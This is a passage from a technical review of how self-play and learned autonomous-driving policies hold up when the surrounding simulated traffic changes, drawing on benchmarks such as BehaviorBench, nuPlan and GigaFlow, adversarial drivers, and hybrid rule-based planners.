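Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the policy overfits to the cars it trained with. The scores alone are weak support for this, because PDM's score also fell, from 29.2 among the self-play cars to 8.4 among cautious ones. PDM did not train with any of these cars, so it can't have overfitted to them, yet it lost more than two thirds of its score, compared with about a third for the self-play policy. Cautious drivers wait at junctions and block the road behind them, and PDM cannot change lanes to get round them. It reached its goal in 9% of scenes with cautious cars, compared with 31% with the self-play cars. Much of the self-play policy's drop in cautious traffic may therefore reflect a harder task.

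SMART traffic makes it easier to tell the two explanations apart. PDM did slightly better there than among the self-play cars, so the task had probably not become harder, but the self-play policy dropped 12 points.

Collisions are the clearest evidence of overfitting. Moving from its own copies to IDM or SMART traffic raised the policy's at-fault collisions from 5 in 1,000 scenes to 40 or 46. PDM's went from 9 to 17 or 10. One objection is that PDM spends much of its time waiting, and the benchmark never counts a stationary car as being at fault. Dividing collisions by completed trips allows for this, at least roughly:

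| Surrounding traffic | Self-play policy, collisions per 100 completed trips | PDM, collisions per 100 completed trips |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| IDM | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| SMART | 5.6 | 3.2 |

The policy's collisions per completed trip rise about tenfold in both IDM and SMART traffic, while PDM's roughly double with IDM and hardly change with SMART. But the policy still has fewer collisions per completed trip than PDM in IDM traffic, so a policy can be badly overfitted to the traffic it trained with and still drive better than an alternative in unfamiliar traffic. In cautious traffic, the collision rates of both the policy and PDM rise several-fold, so collisions there are not evidence of overfitting.

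The highest collision rate, 21.2%, came with recorded cars, which can't react to make room. Replayed traffic can exaggerate how badly a policy drives. In *AETHER* (2026), between 39% and 47% of test drives in replayed traffic ended in a collision, mostly because a recorded car drove into the back of a robot that had left the recorded path. Using cars that could react reduced the collisions that weren't the robot's fault from 195 to 9 in 656 paired drives, while the number that were its fault did not change significantly. Distelzweig and colleagues generally do not blame the robot when another car hits it from behind, so such collisions probably explain only a small part of the 21.2%. A policy trained among cars that respond to it may also pull out in front of recorded cars, expecting them to respond.

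*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) also provides some evidence against severe overfitting. Its policies adapt to a new city through self-play, and their gains persisted in replayed traffic and when policies from separate training runs drove together. The two findings are compatible, because a policy can improve on its starting point with every kind of partner and still do best with its own copies. Policies from separate runs of the same training procedure may also drive much alike, which would make pairing them a milder test than IDM or cautious traffic.

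### Slow traffic again

SMART can also control the robot. Like the black-box predictors in the driver study, it is a network fitted to recorded behaviour. The SMART-controlled robot caused a collision in 4.3% of scenes when SMART also controlled the other cars. The rate was 17.9% among aggressive cars, 22.9% among normal ones and 35.7% among cautious ones, rising as the traffic's speed limit fell. In the merge, slow drivers likewise did the clearest harm to the black-box model. PDM's collision rate also rose in cautious traffic, but by only about 6 percentage points.

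Distelzweig and colleagues also report how far each kind of simulated traffic strays from the recorded movements, which measures the size of the deviation independently of the robot's results. The average distance was 3.7 metres for SMART traffic, 5.4 for aggressive, 7.4 for IDM and 14.1 for cautious. Across all eight kinds of traffic, with recorded cars at zero, the rank correlation between this distance and SMART's collision rate as a planner is about 0.62. That is based on only eight points, and self-play traffic is a large exception. Self-play cars strayed 6.5 metres on average, yet SMART had its lowest collision rate among them, perhaps because they are good at getting out of the way.

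### Replacing the Intelligent Driver Model with learned traffic

Most tests of driving policies use only IDM traffic, in which drivers don't react to a merging car until it is in their lane. Suppose an IDM driver is travelling at 10 metres per second, 40 metres behind a car at the same speed. With the settings in BehaviorBench ($v_0 = 15$, $s_0 = 1$, $T = 1.5$, $a = 1$), the desired gap is 16 metres and the driver accelerates at 0.64 metres per second squared. A robot 8 metres ahead in the next lane, also at 10 metres per second, has no effect because the formula includes only the car in front. Once the robot is in the lane, the gap drops to 8 metres and the driver brakes at 3.2 metres per second squared. A policy tested only in this traffic never has to deal with a driver who sees the merge coming and speeds up, or one who makes room early.

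Two teams replaced the IDM cars in nuPlan, a simulator and benchmark built from about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, used SMART. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, used a diffusion model, a network that generates movements by gradually removing noise. Both tested planners on nuPlan's hard scenes, with scores from 0 to 100:

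| Planner | IDM to SMART (Hagedorn and colleagues) | IDM to diffusion model (Peng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 76 to 74 | 75.2 to 67.3 |
| IDM as the planner (rules) | 62 to 55 | 62.3 to 57.5 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 59 to 58 | 60.3 to 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68 to 63 | 68.8 to 75.7 |
| Recorded human path, replayed | 69 to 64 | 68.8 to 85.9 |

PDM-Closed is the same rule-based planner as in BehaviorBench. PlanTF and Diffusion Planner are networks trained to imitate recorded drivers.

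The two teams' scores with IDM agree to within two points, but switching to learned traffic raised PlanTF's score by 13 points in one study and lowered it by 1 in the other. Peng and colleagues conclude that realistic traffic reveals interactive skills that IDM had hidden. The last row of the table, for a car that replays the recorded human's path, suggests another explanation. This car can't respond to anything, so its score depends on how well the traffic fits around that path. Its score rose by 17 points in nuPlan-R and fell by 5 with SMART. The cars in nuPlan-R therefore probably stay closer to the recorded scene, partly because the network controls only those that interact most with the robot, while the rest repeat their recorded movements.

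PlanTF, an imitation planner, learned from these kinds of recordings, so the recorded humans are its original drivers and the IDM cars are the changed ones. nuPlan-R may therefore have brought it back towards familiar conditions. Its score on nuPlan's ordinary scenes fits this reading, at 85 with replayed traffic, 77 with IDM and 72 with SMART. But not every learned planner benefited from nuPlan-R. The score of RasterModel, which plans from an overhead image of the scene, fell slightly on the hard scenes, from 52.4 to 51.1.

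On the ordinary scenes, changing from IDM to SMART lowered the scores of imitation planners by 5.2 points on average and those of rule-based planners by 2.0. On the hard scenes, imitation planners lost 2.8 points and rule-based planners lost 4.5. Hagedorn and colleagues suggest that fixed rules are adequate in simple traffic but can't express the negotiation a tight merge requires.

CaRL, a model-free policy trained by trial and error among IDM cars, was the best planner in SMART traffic. *CaRL* (2025) had reported nearly equal scores in replayed and IDM traffic, 91.3 and 90.6, while imitation planners had difficulty with the switch. With SMART, CaRL lost only 3 points on both the ordinary and the hard scenes. A policy trained with a single kind of driver therefore does not always score much lower when the traffic changes, at least when most scenes require little negotiation.

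Hagedorn and colleagues tested lane changes at three traffic densities, and the results were different in the densest traffic, where CaRL's score fell from 66 with IDM-controlled cars to 29 with SMART-controlled ones. They attribute this drop to CaRL's training among IDM cars. But PlanTF, which learned from recordings, also fell, from 74 to 42, and two other imitation planners fell from 61 to 0. PDM-Closed fell less, from 62 to 46. A lane change is often impossible at this density, so some of each drop comes from the difficulty of the task.

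Hagedorn and colleagues say the learned planners reach a sudden "tipping point", whereas the rule-based ones get worse gradually. This is plausible, since a learned planner may attempt a lane change that a rule-based planner would not. But each density had only ten scenes, and an at-fault collision reduces a scene's score to zero. One more such collision can therefore lower the average score by up to 10 points, which makes any decline look more abrupt.

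### Drivers who give way and drivers who cause crashes

Two equally large changes in a driver's behavior can have very different effects on the robot. In the earlier worst-case example, a driver with a 5% chance of causing a crash at each step reduced the robot's expected reward by more than a third. A driver with a 5% chance at each step of leaving the robot extra room would differ from the original driver by just as much, but would not reduce the robot's reward.

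Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, tested how a simulated pedestrian coped when drivers became more considerate. The pedestrian could stop, walk, run or step back while crossing the road. The researchers trained it by trial and error among cars that did not give way to pedestrians, then moved it without retraining to slower, sparser traffic in which drivers yielded much more. In the new traffic, its risk of collision was low from the start, but it was more timid than it needed to be. Further training mainly made it hesitate less, run and step back less often, and walk across more directly.

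Slower and sparser traffic is also easier to cross, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of yielding. Moving the same policy to a new map, with roughly similar traffic, raised its collision rate from 7.5% to 9.5%. The self-play car had made the opposite kind of move. It went from driving among copies of itself, which respond to it as it would respond to them, to driving among drivers who may not. Yielding also doesn't always help, since a driver who waits leaves a gap for a pedestrian but, as PDM's results show, can block a car stuck behind.

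Other researchers look for the most harmful driver on purpose. For a fixed policy $\pi$, they search a set of possible drivers $\mathcal{C}$ for the one that leaves the robot with the least reward:

$$c_{\text{worst}} = \arg\min_{c \in \mathcal{C}} J(\pi, c)$$

In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) approximated this search on a simulated highway. They first trained the robot's driving policy among IDM cars, then trained another car, the attacker, to make the robot crash. The attacker's reward was 1 if only the robot crashed, 0.5 if both crashed and −1 if only the attacker crashed. The robot's reward fell, as expected. The penalty for crashing alone gave the attacker a reason to drive competently, but no reason to drive like a person.

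An attacker can also create crashes that nobody could avoid, which reveal little about the policy. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) therefore checks whether braking would have prevented the crash. In 82 cases where the car in front braked hard, the failure rate was 57% against 14% for a planner called Flow Planner, and 28% against 9% for Diffusion Planner. Almost all the failures were at-fault collisions with the braking car. Hard braking is not unusual, and the panicking driver in the original study did much the same.

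*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) tests driving policies in hostile traffic adapted to each policy's weaknesses. A hybrid policy with learned components failed in about 26% of cases, less often than a rule-based policy or IDM, though its failures tended to be more severe. It handled low-speed encounters well but was still prone to failure when other cars intervened aggressively at high speed.

Policies can overfit to hostile drivers too. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) compares several ways of training a policy against attackers. Policies trained by the older methods often did well against the attacks used in training but worse against new ones.

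## Training with varied or difficult drivers

How unfamiliar a driver is depends on which drivers the robot trained with. If some of those drivers yielded and others held speed, a new driver can differ greatly from most of them and still resemble one. Training with a wider range of drivers might therefore turn a large deviation into a small one.

In the made-up merge, a robot scores 4 for merging ahead of a driver who yields, 2 for waiting, and −20 for merging into the path of a driver who holds speed. A robot trained only with drivers who yield will merge every time and score −20 with the first driver who doesn't. If 80% of the training drivers yield, 20% hold speed, and the robot cannot tell them apart, merging scores 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 20 = −0.8 on average, so the robot learns to wait and scores 2 with everyone. It avoids the crash but gives up 2 points with every driver who would have yielded.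 A robot that could tell the two kinds apart would average 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6. Varied training therefore helps more if the robot can work out which kind of driver it has met.

### Racing opponents with adjustable settings

Moustafa and Dusparic (2025), in *Context-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, gave some of their robots this information directly. In their simulator of one-tenth-scale racing cars, the robot started behind one or three opponents, each following a racing line computed in advance. The simulator multiplied each opponent's speed by $1 + \lambda_v c_v$, and the distance ahead at which it aimed its steering by $1 + \lambda_\theta c_\theta$. The settings $c_v$ and $c_\theta$ changed from race to race, while the constants $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_\theta$ were fixed for each track.

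In training, both settings varied at random between −0.15 and +0.15. In testing, they ranged from −0.3 to +0.3 in steps of 0.1, which gives 49 combinations, nine of them inside the training range. Moustafa and Dusparic ran 50 laps with each combination and averaged the results over five training runs.

The basic robot used DreamerV3, a learning method built around a *world model*, a network that compresses what the robot senses into an internal state and predicts how that state and the reward will change after each action. The policy then trains on sequences that the world model generates, here 10 steps or one second long. The world model also has to predict the opponents, but it has no separate part for them and no built-in assumption about why they act. A variant called cRSSM also receives the opponents' two settings as inputs. Moustafa and Dusparic's own variant, cMask, multiplies each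 setting by a learned number between 0 and 1, so that the robot can ignore the settings when they don't matter, for example when no opponent is near. They also tried a model-free policy, but it covered less than a quarter of the lap on average, even with familiar opponents.

The table shows the effect of moving the settings outside the training range. Progress is the share of the lap that the robot completed, and changes in progress are relative. The collision figures are the percentage of laps that ended in a crash with an opponent, first inside the training range and then outside it.

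| Track, opponents | Progress, DreamerV3 | Progress, cRSSM | Progress, cMask | Collisions, DreamerV3 | Collisions, cRSSM | Collisions, cMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESP, one | −4.7% | −16.3% | −2.9% | 34 to 37 | 19 to 29 | 53 to 47 |
| ESP, three | −19.4% | −16.5% | −15.7% | 37 to 39 | 41 to 41 | 29 to 37 |
| GBR, one | −12.1% | −6.4% | −8.8% | 20 to 29 | 21 to 25 | 19 to 27 |
| GBR, three | −15.0% | −14.6% | −8.7% | 30 to 38 | 7 to 21 | 26 to 30 |

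These changes are calculated from the published scores. Moustafa and Dusparic report a drop of 0.65% for DreamerV3 with one opponent on the ESP track, which would have been the smallest in that set-up, but their scores give 4.7%. With the corrected figure, cMask loses the least progress in three of the four set-ups.

However, a method can lose little performance outside the training range and still drive poorly. With one opponent on the ESP track, cMask completed less of the lap and crashed more often than the other two methods, both inside and outside the training range, so its performance had little room to fall. With three opponents on the GBR track, cRSSM's collisions nearly tripled, but it still crashed less than the other two.

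The evidence is mixed for Moustafa and Dusparic's conclusion that robots told the settings generalise better and drive more safely. Averaged over the four set-ups, progress fell by 13% for both DreamerV3 and cRSSM and by 9% for cMask. Outside the training range, cRSSM crashed in 29% of laps, compared with 35% for cMask and 36% for DreamerV3. Knowing the settings seems to have helped cMask keep its progress and cRSSM avoid collisions.

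All three robots made less progress outside the training range in every set-up, so training against a narrow range of opponents did not fully prepare them for a range twice as wide. The experiment cannot show how much the variety helped, because every robot trained with the same range and none trained against a single fixed opponent. The average over unfamiliar opponents also combines slow ones, who are easy to catch and to hit, with fast ones, who may drive away.

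Moustafa and Dusparic acknowledge that they assumed the settings were fixed and observable, and that two numbers described an opponent completely. These assumptions are a more basic obstacle to using the method on a road, where a robot car would have to infer the settings from what a driver does. A driver may give no sign of them until the robot starts to merge.

### Varying what drivers want

GigaFlow, a simulator and training system from Apple, varies its drivers much more widely and gives the robot no information about what the others are like. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a policy by self-play with up to 150 road users at a time. One network controls them all, including trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. In ordinary self-play, every driver would then have the same goals, so GigaFlow uses *reward conditioning*,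 in which each road user has its own random reward weights and the network receives them as input.

The reward can be written like the human's reward in the theory-of-mind model:

$$r_i = \theta_i^\top \phi(s, a_i), \qquad a_i \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_i, \theta_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ holds the weights of road user $i$, $\phi$ lists features such as progress towards a goal, collisions, lane-keeping and red lights, $s$ is the state, and $o_i$ is what that user observes. A high weight on collisions makes the network drive cautiously, and a low weight on red lights makes it more likely to run them. A few of the drivers in training would drive against traffic.

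Each road user receives only its own weights. Another driver $j$ therefore looks to it like a random draw from the whole population:

$$P(a_j \mid o_j) = \int \pi(a_j \mid o_j, \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the distribution from which the weights come. A policy that assumed everyone would yield would soon crash into someone who doesn't, so it has to learn behaviour that works across the population. It is in the position of the robot in the made-up merge that cannot tell the drivers apart, except that it can use whatever another car's position and speed reveal. It has no memory of earlier moments, so it cannot build up a picture of one particular driver.

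Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested a single policy on three public benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training it on any of them. It beat the best earlier planner on each, although those planners had been trained or designed for that benchmark. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. By the team's own analysis, only five were avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a simulated car had swerved into the car the policy was driving, or the scene had begun with a collision already under way.

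This is far better than BehaviorBench's self-play policy, which trained without reward conditioning and caused collisions in 4% of scenes among IDM cars. The comparison is very rough because Distelzweig and colleagues chose those scenes for their difficulty. GigaFlow's policy also trained for ten times as many steps, on randomly distorted maps and with noise in its observations and movements. Reward conditioning may explain much of its robustness, but these results do not separate the effect of conditioning from the effects of the other training differences.

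The tests also cover a narrower range of drivers than the training did. nuPlan and Waymax controlled the surrounding cars with variants of the IDM, and CARLA used other rules, although Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe the policy as driving amid human drivers. The best-known result, an average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents, comes from self-play in which the team reduced the noise and gave every road user weights that put safety first. It therefore measures how rarely careful copies of the policy have incidents with one another, and doesn't show how the policy handles drivers that aren't copies of it.

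### What the variety costs and what it leaves out

A full GigaFlow training run covers 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. Distelzweig and colleagues count this as one of the method's two practical drawbacks, but the run takes under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the cost at under $5 per million kilometres, or less than $8,000 in total. The other drawback, which may be harder to remove, is that engineers still have to choose the range from which the reward weights are drawn, even though they no longer have to choose a single set for training. A poor range could leave out the drivers who matter.

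This training method also doesn't guarantee a good driver. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, built a similar system around a map of Tartu in Estonia. Each driver's penalty for a collision grew with its speed and was scaled by a random coefficient between 0 and 1, so some drivers put avoiding crashes above everything else while others largely ignored them. Their two policies, trained on the equivalent of 57 and 630 years of driving, scored 29 and 30 out of 100 on CARLA's standard test routes, compared with GigaFlow's 93.

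Most of the gap had little to do with other drivers. The policies took wrong turns, broke rules that the training reward didn't penalise, and sometimes used the oncoming lane to get round a red light without being penalised. At avoiding collisions with vehicles, the better of the two policies was roughly level with GigaFlow. One failure did involve other drivers. When the robot pulled out to pass a car and met an oncoming one, both braked in time but then did nothing to resolve the stand-off.

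Sisask and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence that variety in training can help with an unfamiliar change, although they varied the robot's own car. During training, they multiplied every steering and acceleration command by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1. They then tested policies in CARLA, where cars respond to commands in a more complicated way than those in training. Policies trained without the hidden factors steered too much or too little there and made no meaningful progress.

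Reward conditioning varies drivers' preferences, so it leaves out some of the changed drivers in the original study. A myopic driver plans less far ahead, and there may be no reward weights that reproduce this. The panicking driver follows a fixed rule instead of weighing outcomes. *SHRED* (2026) makes the related criticism that GigaFlow's road users all share one movement model and one way of generating goals. *SHRED* trains vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians with separate movement models and separate ways of generating goals.

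Varying the reward weights can also miss differences in convention. Two drivers who want the same things can still disagree about who should go first at a narrow bridge. In self-play, the same network controls every car, so the cars can settle on a convention that no person would expect, and changing their reward weights may not change it. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce conventions that work well among the cars but are incompatible with people. They address this by adding a small amount of human driving data.

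### Can a worse driver be a better training partner?

The drivers used in training can also differ in how hard they are to drive beside. The German motorway experiment by Jiang and colleagues compared eight driver models. Three were rule-based, each combining a standard car-following formula (the IDM, Gipps or Krauß) with a rule for changing lanes. Three were neural networks trained to imitate the recorded drivers. The last two accelerated and steered at random, one with a wider range of steering than the other.

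The team fitted the models to 40 recordings for training and to 20 others for testing, except for the random drivers, which needed no fitting. They trained a model-free policy with each model and tested each policy with all eight models, for 100 drives per pair. The policies chose among five actions, such as accelerating or moving one lane to the left, and earned reward for driving fast without crashing.

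When the test traffic followed the IDM, the policy trained with the IDM scored 26.9. The policies trained with Gipps, Krauß and the three networks all scored higher, and the only ones that didn't were those trained with random drivers. The margins must have been small, because a 30-second drive earns at most 30 points under the simulator's usual settings. Each policy's score also came from only three training runs. But similar reversals occurred with other test drivers and in the team's handover task.

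Policies trained with rule-based drivers did worst when they met the networks. Policies trained with the networks held up relatively well among rule-based drivers. The networks were not good drivers, as the crash rates show:

| Driver model | Kind | Crash rate | Average divergence from recorded driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gipps | Rules | 0% | 0.23 |
| Krauß | Rules | 0% | 0.29 |
| IDM | Rules | 0.06% | 0.31 |
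| Simple network | Imitation | 63% | 0.03 |
| Mixture network | Imitation | 49% | 0.10 |
| Attention network | Imitation | 45% | 0.15 |
| Random | Random | 91% | 0.05 |
| Random, wider steering | Random | 98% | 0.06 |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the networks' bad driving worked like adversarial training because it made the robot practise with cars that cut in or lose control. A robot trained among IDM cars rarely faces an emergency it did not cause, so it learns little about escaping one.

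The random drivers crashed most but were poor training partners, so difficulty alone did not make a driver useful for training. The team's explanation is that difficult behaviour must still have some structure for the robot to learn from. A random driver does not respond to the robot, so the robot cannot learn how its actions affect the driver's. Many of the crashes were probably also unavoidable, so penalising the robot for them would not have taught it which action to choose.

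### What happens to the claim about closeness

These results do not contradict the finding that models transfer better when the changes in the driver are small. The limits on the harm from a small change compare one policy's scores with two drivers, so they support only the claim that a given policy does worse as the test driver moves further from its training driver. The experiment counts against a different claim, that the best policy for a given test driver comes from the most similar training driver, because the policy trained with the IDM was not the best one among IDM cars.

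The second claim would follow if training always found the best policy for the training driver. Let $\pi_o$ be the policy trained with driver $o$, $\pi_c$ the one trained with driver $c$, and $L$ the shortfall from the best possible score, as before. When both drive beside $c$,

$$J(\pi_o, c) > J(\pi_c, c) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad L(\pi_o, c) < L(\pi_c, c)$$

If training with $c$ had been perfect, $L(\pi_c, c)$ would be zero and no other policy could do better. The policy trained with the IDM must therefore have fallen short of the best policy for the IDM cars in the test. Refitting the model to other recordings may explain part of the shortfall, but incomplete learning is a more likely cause. Each policy was trained for only 40,000 steps, compared with a trillion for GigaFlow. Longer training might shrink the advantage of training with a mismatched partner, though Jiang and colleagues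 did not test this.

Transfer between the IDM and the networks worked much better in one direction than the other, which is also a problem for the first claim, at least if distance is the same both ways. The datasets from Stuttgart and Sunnyvale showed a similar imbalance, and the explanation there was that varied training data cover narrower test data. That explanation works here for the networks but not for the random drivers, whose actions varied the most.

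The divergences in the table can be very misleading about how closely a model resembles human drivers. Jiang and colleagues calculated them separately for speed, acceleration, the gap to the car ahead and the difference in speed, then averaged the four. By this measure, a driver who accelerates and steers at random is much closer to real people than the IDM is. One reason is that the Kullback-Leibler divergence, taken in this direction, heavily penalises a model for rarely doing what people do, but barely penalises it for also doing things they never do. The measure also doesn't account for crashes.

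Even so, choosing the training partner with the lowest average divergence would have worked well on the motorway. The simple network had the lowest divergence there, and the policy trained with it had the highest average score across all eight test drivers. In the handover task, the same method would have selected the worst partner of the six. The team tried several other measures of similarity, but none reliably identified good training partners in both tasks. They regard this as a form of objective mismatch. The only dependable way for an engineer to find out whether a simulated driver is a good training partner is therefore to train a policy with it and test the result.

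### Combining rules with a learned policy

An engineer can also leave the training drivers as they are and limit what the policy can do. Distelzweig and colleagues built a hybrid of the two planners tested in unfamiliar traffic above, the rule-based PDM and the policy trained by self-play. At every step, the car follows the best of PDM's 15 proposals if it scores above zero. If all 15 would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the learned policy takes over.

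The hybrid takes several of the actions that the policy rates highest, simulates each for one second assuming the other cars keep their present velocity, and picks the one with the best result. It switches from rules to the policy when the rules have no acceptable plan, whether or not the traffic is unfamiliar. Sun and colleagues proposed a different trigger and the reverse order for predictors, with the network as the default and the planning-based model as the fallback.

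On the 1,000 busy scenes, the hybrid scored higher than the learned policy alone in seven of the eight kinds of traffic:

| Surrounding traffic | Hybrid's score | Difference from the self-play policy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 74.0 | +14.5 |
| IDM | 57.1 | +12.0 |
| SMART | 62.9 | +15.7 |
| Recorded cars | 52.4 | +15.3 |
| Aggressive | 53.2 | +6.7 |
| Normal | 47.0 | +4.4 |
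| Cautious | 39.1 | −1.0 |
| Mixture | 44.9 | +2.3 |

Part of the gain may come from how the hybrid scores actions. It compares the policy's actions using the benchmark's own grading formula, which includes terms for comfort and lane-keeping. The learned policy did badly on both, and Distelzweig and colleagues say the hybrid still has clear room for improvement on them.

The deficit in cautious traffic is too small to be strong evidence, since scores there varied by several points between training runs. But the hybrid's advantage shrank or disappeared among all the reward-conditioned drivers, and it was smallest where PDM performed worst. Cautious cars often block the road, and under a constant-velocity forecast, a stopped car never moves again.

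The hybrid also remained sensitive to a change of traffic. Its score fell by 23% when IDM cars replaced copies of the self-play policy, compared with 24% for the policy alone. With cautious cars instead, its score fell by 47%, compared with 32% for the policy alone. On nuPlan's standard scenes, where PDM already scores 92.1, the hybrid scored 92.5. On interPlan, a set of harder scenes adapted from nuPlan, it scored 43.2, about one point more than the learned policy and less than two points more than PDM.
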